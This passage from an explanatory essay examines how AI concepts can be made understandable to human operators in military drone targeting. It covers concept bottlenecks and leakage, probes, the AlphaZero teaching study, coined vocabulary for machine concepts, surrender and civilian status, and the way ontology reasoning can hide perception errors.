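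Researchers also worry about leakage, in which a concept's value contains information unrelated to the concept. Suppose the "mounted gun" unit outputs 0.93 for vehicles in fields and 0.97 for vehicles on roads. The operator sees "gun: yes" in both cases, but the final stage can use the difference to tell whether the vehicle is in a field or on a road. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes leakage about other concepts from leakage about the final answer, and notes that accurate concept predictions don't rule out either.

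*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as surplus accuracy:

Λ = max(model's accuracy − best accuracy possible from the true concepts, 0)

Suppose 100 vehicles have identical true values for all three concepts, and 80 of them are military. The best guess from the concepts alone is to call them all military, which is right 80 per cent of the time. If the model is right 95 per cent of the time, Λ is 15 percentage points, and the extra accuracy must come from information that the concept names don't cover.

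When the platoon leader overrides 0.93 with 1, she also erases any information the decimals contained, so a correct edit can make a leaky model less accurate. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy: turning each value into a yes or no before the final stage, which leaves much less room for hidden information.

Newer results on corrections look encouraging. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), the bottleneck is a written caption of the image, and a separate program classifies the caption. Adding one correct concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points on the types of image the model most often got wrong. But the researchers chose the top-ranked concept for the correct answer, which comes close to giving the answer away. A platoon leader who doesn't yet know what the vehicle is can't choose her corrections this way.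 She also has time for only a few. The tests in *Measuring What Matters* (2026) include such a limit by capping the number of concepts a person may correct.

### Looking for a concept inside a trained model

An army that buys a finished drone usually can't retrain the drone's network around a list of concepts, but it can look for those concepts with a probe, a simple formula that researchers fit to the network's internal activity.

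At any moment, that activity is a long list of numbers. Researchers collect the lists for images that contain, say, a village and for images that don't, then look for a direction that separates the two groups. To score a new image, they multiply its numbers by those of the direction and add up the results. With three numbers in place of thousands:

activity (2, −1, 3), direction (0.5, −1, 0)

score = 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−1) + 3 × 0 = 2

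If the threshold is 1, the probe reports a village.

Probes can find human concepts even in systems trained without human data. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became superhuman at chess by playing only against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could read many human chess concepts from its network.

But *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) found that the match between human concepts and a network's representations can weaken in deeper layers. In a different chess model that plays at grandmaster level, the early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to the model's playing strength, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent.

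A probe also shows only that the network's activity contains the information, not that the machine uses it. A probe for "civilian" might work perfectly on UAV 3's camera network while the drone's behaviour depends on something else. To find out, a researcher has to change the activity along the probe's direction and see whether the drone behaves differently.

### Teaching people the machine's concepts

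Bottlenecks and probes both start from a human term. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead started from the machine's concepts and tried to teach people ones that only the machine had.

They looked for directions in AlphaZero's internal activity that scored at least as high along the line of play it chose as along the lines it rejected:

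v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

(Here v is the direction, z⁺ is the activity at a point in the chosen line, and z⁻ is the activity at the same point in a rejected line.)

Of the many candidate concepts, the researchers kept only those they could teach to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, which eliminated 97.6 per cent. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the rest because patterns from human games could describe those concepts about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games.

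The students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
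| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25 per cent) | 24 of 51 (47 per cent) |

Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a trade that most players learn to avoid. White is better after this trade because Black's pawn has advanced, and would lose if it hadn't.

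Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. Four people is a very small sample, and some puzzles may have been harder than others. The grandmasters might also have simply learned to look for strange moves. When the researchers taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, they also trained it on unrelated positions to check for a general effect, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters.

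Doing this with a platoon would also be hard. Each chess game has a clear result, and computers can check any move, so a student has good reason to trust AlphaZero's unnatural ideas. A platoon leader who sees UAV 3 do something strange can't tell whether its network has a better concept or a faulty one. It is also unclear what an ontology should record. The researchers had trouble putting the concepts into words and couldn't say exactly what two puzzles for the same concept had in common. An ontology entry could still link a made-up name to a set of examples.

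### Do people need new words for what machines represent?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people need made-up names for machines' concepts. Their premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where their concepts seem to match. A familiar word hides this difference. For example, researchers who find a unit in a network that responds to positive reviews and call it the "sentiment neuron" will tend to assume that it represents what people mean by sentiment. A new word, such as "sentiment-M" with M for "machine", would remind them that the two probably differ.

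They want new words both for expressing human concepts to machines and for expressing machine concepts to people. As a demonstration, they trained new words for a language model while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. One expresses a human idea of how long an answer should be, so that a user can put it in an ordinary request. Another stands for what the model treats as a good answer, so that people can use the word and see what the model produces.

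One objection to coining new words is that people can describe any new concept with the words they have. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible but think the descriptions would be long and awkward, like having to explain what a house is every time you mention one. That is a good reason to coin words, but it falls short of their title's claim that we can't understand AI without them. The chess study also weakens that claim, because the grandmasters improved without words for the concepts.

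Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as models get larger and learn from more human text, because a machine that outperforms people must have learned things that people don't know. Their argument counters another objection, that the gap will close by itself as models grow.

The best evidence that ordinary words can describe much of what a model represents comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), in which Anthropic researchers studied the company's own Claude models. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they identified the pattern of internal activity that, on average over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. They could then see which words' patterns were active at any point, including words that never appear in the output.

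The researchers also swapped the pattern for one word with the pattern for another. When a model is given the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the pattern for "spider" is active inside it and it answers 8. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this, the swap produced the matching new answer 54 per cent of the time in the smallest model and 70 per cent in two larger ones. So the patterns affect the model's conclusions in the way the words would predict, rather than only correlating with the words.

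The same paper also reports contrary evidence. The word patterns account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the models' internal activity, and some tasks don't depend on them. In one test, a model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still wrote Spanish when asked to continue the passage. If a drone's model worked like this, its report on what it was avoiding could come from one representation and its flight path from another.

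The method also can't settle whether machines have concepts that people have no word for, because it looks only for patterns linked to single words in the vocabulary. It shows that existing words work well as labels for part of what a language model does. Hewitt and colleagues' advice seems sensible for a camera network that has never learned any language. A display could simply read "matches truck profile 4" instead of "military truck". Like "polygon 14", that label would probably prompt questions that a familiar word does not. But 200 such profiles would be far too many for operators to learn.

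### Civilian, surrender and hostile intent

Some of the most important terms in an order refer to a person's status or intentions, which a camera doesn't record directly, since it records only shapes, movement and heat. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, defines civilians roughly as people who don't belong to the armed forces, and requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. It also protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, as long as they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape. Hostile intent, which many rules of engagement accept as grounds for self-defence, is roughly an imminent threat to use force.

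People who think machines can approximate such categories point out that soldiers also have to infer intent from indicators, such as raised hands, a white flag, a weapon on the ground, or a vehicle speeding up towards a checkpoint. A network could learn the same indicators from examples and would apply them the same way at the end of a 20-hour shift. Testers could also measure its error rate, which few armies know for their soldiers.

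Others argue that the indicators have no fixed meaning. A man with raised hands may be surrendering or waving to his brother, and a wounded soldier may be unable to raise his hands. An enemy who learns which signs the software detects can fake them. Someone also has to weigh the signs against what else is known about the place and answer for the decision, which a program can't do.

*Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece and Cerutti, 2019) describes a hypothetical case that supports both sides. Software monitoring security cameras in a marketplace flags sudden "violent" activity. Nearby microphones have picked up rhythmic chanting, and the two together show that people are performing a harmless local dance. This favours approximation, because an extra indicator cleared up the confusion. But in one version of the case, only an experienced person who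 knows the local culture can make the connection, and the machine's role is to bring the footage and audio to that person's attention.

The argument for judgement is stronger overall, but how much it matters depends on what the term does in the order. A sign of surrender is a reason to hold fire, so a machine can act on it at once and leave the judgement to a person. If the man was only waving, the cost is a delay, though a faked surrender could put soldiers at risk. An ontology can express this in one direction only:

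ShowsSurrenderSign ⊑ ProtectedPendingReview

The ontology should not include a matching axiom that a person who shows no sign of surrender isn't surrendering, because the wounded soldier would then lose his protection. Unlike a sign of surrender, a sign of hostile intent is a reason to use force. If a machine acts on it at once and is wrong, a later review can't correct the mistake.

### An ontology on top of a neural network

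Neural networks are good at recognising things in images, and ontologies are useful for deriving consequences from stated facts, so many designers want to combine them. Preece and Cerutti, in research sponsored by the US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence, describe a design in which networks process sensor data and pass the results to logical reasoning software. That software can send information back, for instance to point a sensor somewhere else. People can ask the system for explanations and tell it things it couldn't have learned, such as what the dance is.

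Each explanation has three layers. Traceability links the result to the network's internal state, for example by marking the movements in the video that triggered the alarm. Justification relates those features to the conclusion. Assurance cites the relevant policy or ontology to give people confidence that the system is doing the right thing. Preece and Cerutti propose this design but report no trial of the whole system.

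A combined design can still pass on a mistake in perception. Suppose UAV 3's networks apply three labels to a farm lorry by the bridge: "truck", "mounted gun" (it is the irrigation pipe again) and "armed person aboard". Each has a confidence of 0.9. The ontology contains this axiom:

Truck ⊓ ∃carries.MountedGun ⊓ ∃carries.ArmedPerson ⊑ MilitaryThreat

Standard OWL reasoning has no way to use the 0.9, so an engineer sets a threshold of 0.8 and enters anything above it as a fact. The reasoner then derives "military threat" with no sign of doubt. Even if the confidence values are accurate and the errors are independent, the chance that all three labels are right is only:

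0.9³ ≈ 0.73

Preece and Cerutti want the networks to pass their uncertainty to the reasoning software. The platoon leader would then see the 73 per cent on screen, which is a real improvement. But the 0.9 comes from a network trained in other conditions. If each label is right only half the time around Aldra, the true figure is about 12 per cent, but the calculation would still give 73.

An ontology can catch some errors of perception if the designers have supplied the right axioms. It could reject a "ship" in an orchard, or a lorry that seems to have driven three kilometres in ten seconds. It can't catch the irrigation pipe mistaken for a gun, because a gun on a truck contradicts none of the axioms. As with the Patriot's label for the Tornado, the reasoner makes the error look better supported, and the explanation cites a correct, official axiom.

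Designers can limit this by recording the network's output as a label it assigned, rather than as a fact about the object. The entry would then read "at 05:40, camera network 2 gave object 17 the label 'mounted gun', confidence 0.9". The conclusion that the object is a threat depends on this entry, so if the platoon leader rejects the label, the software can withdraw everything that followed from it. To recognize a wrong label, she needs to see the picture next to the conclusion, because the words "military threat" would not make her think of irrigation.
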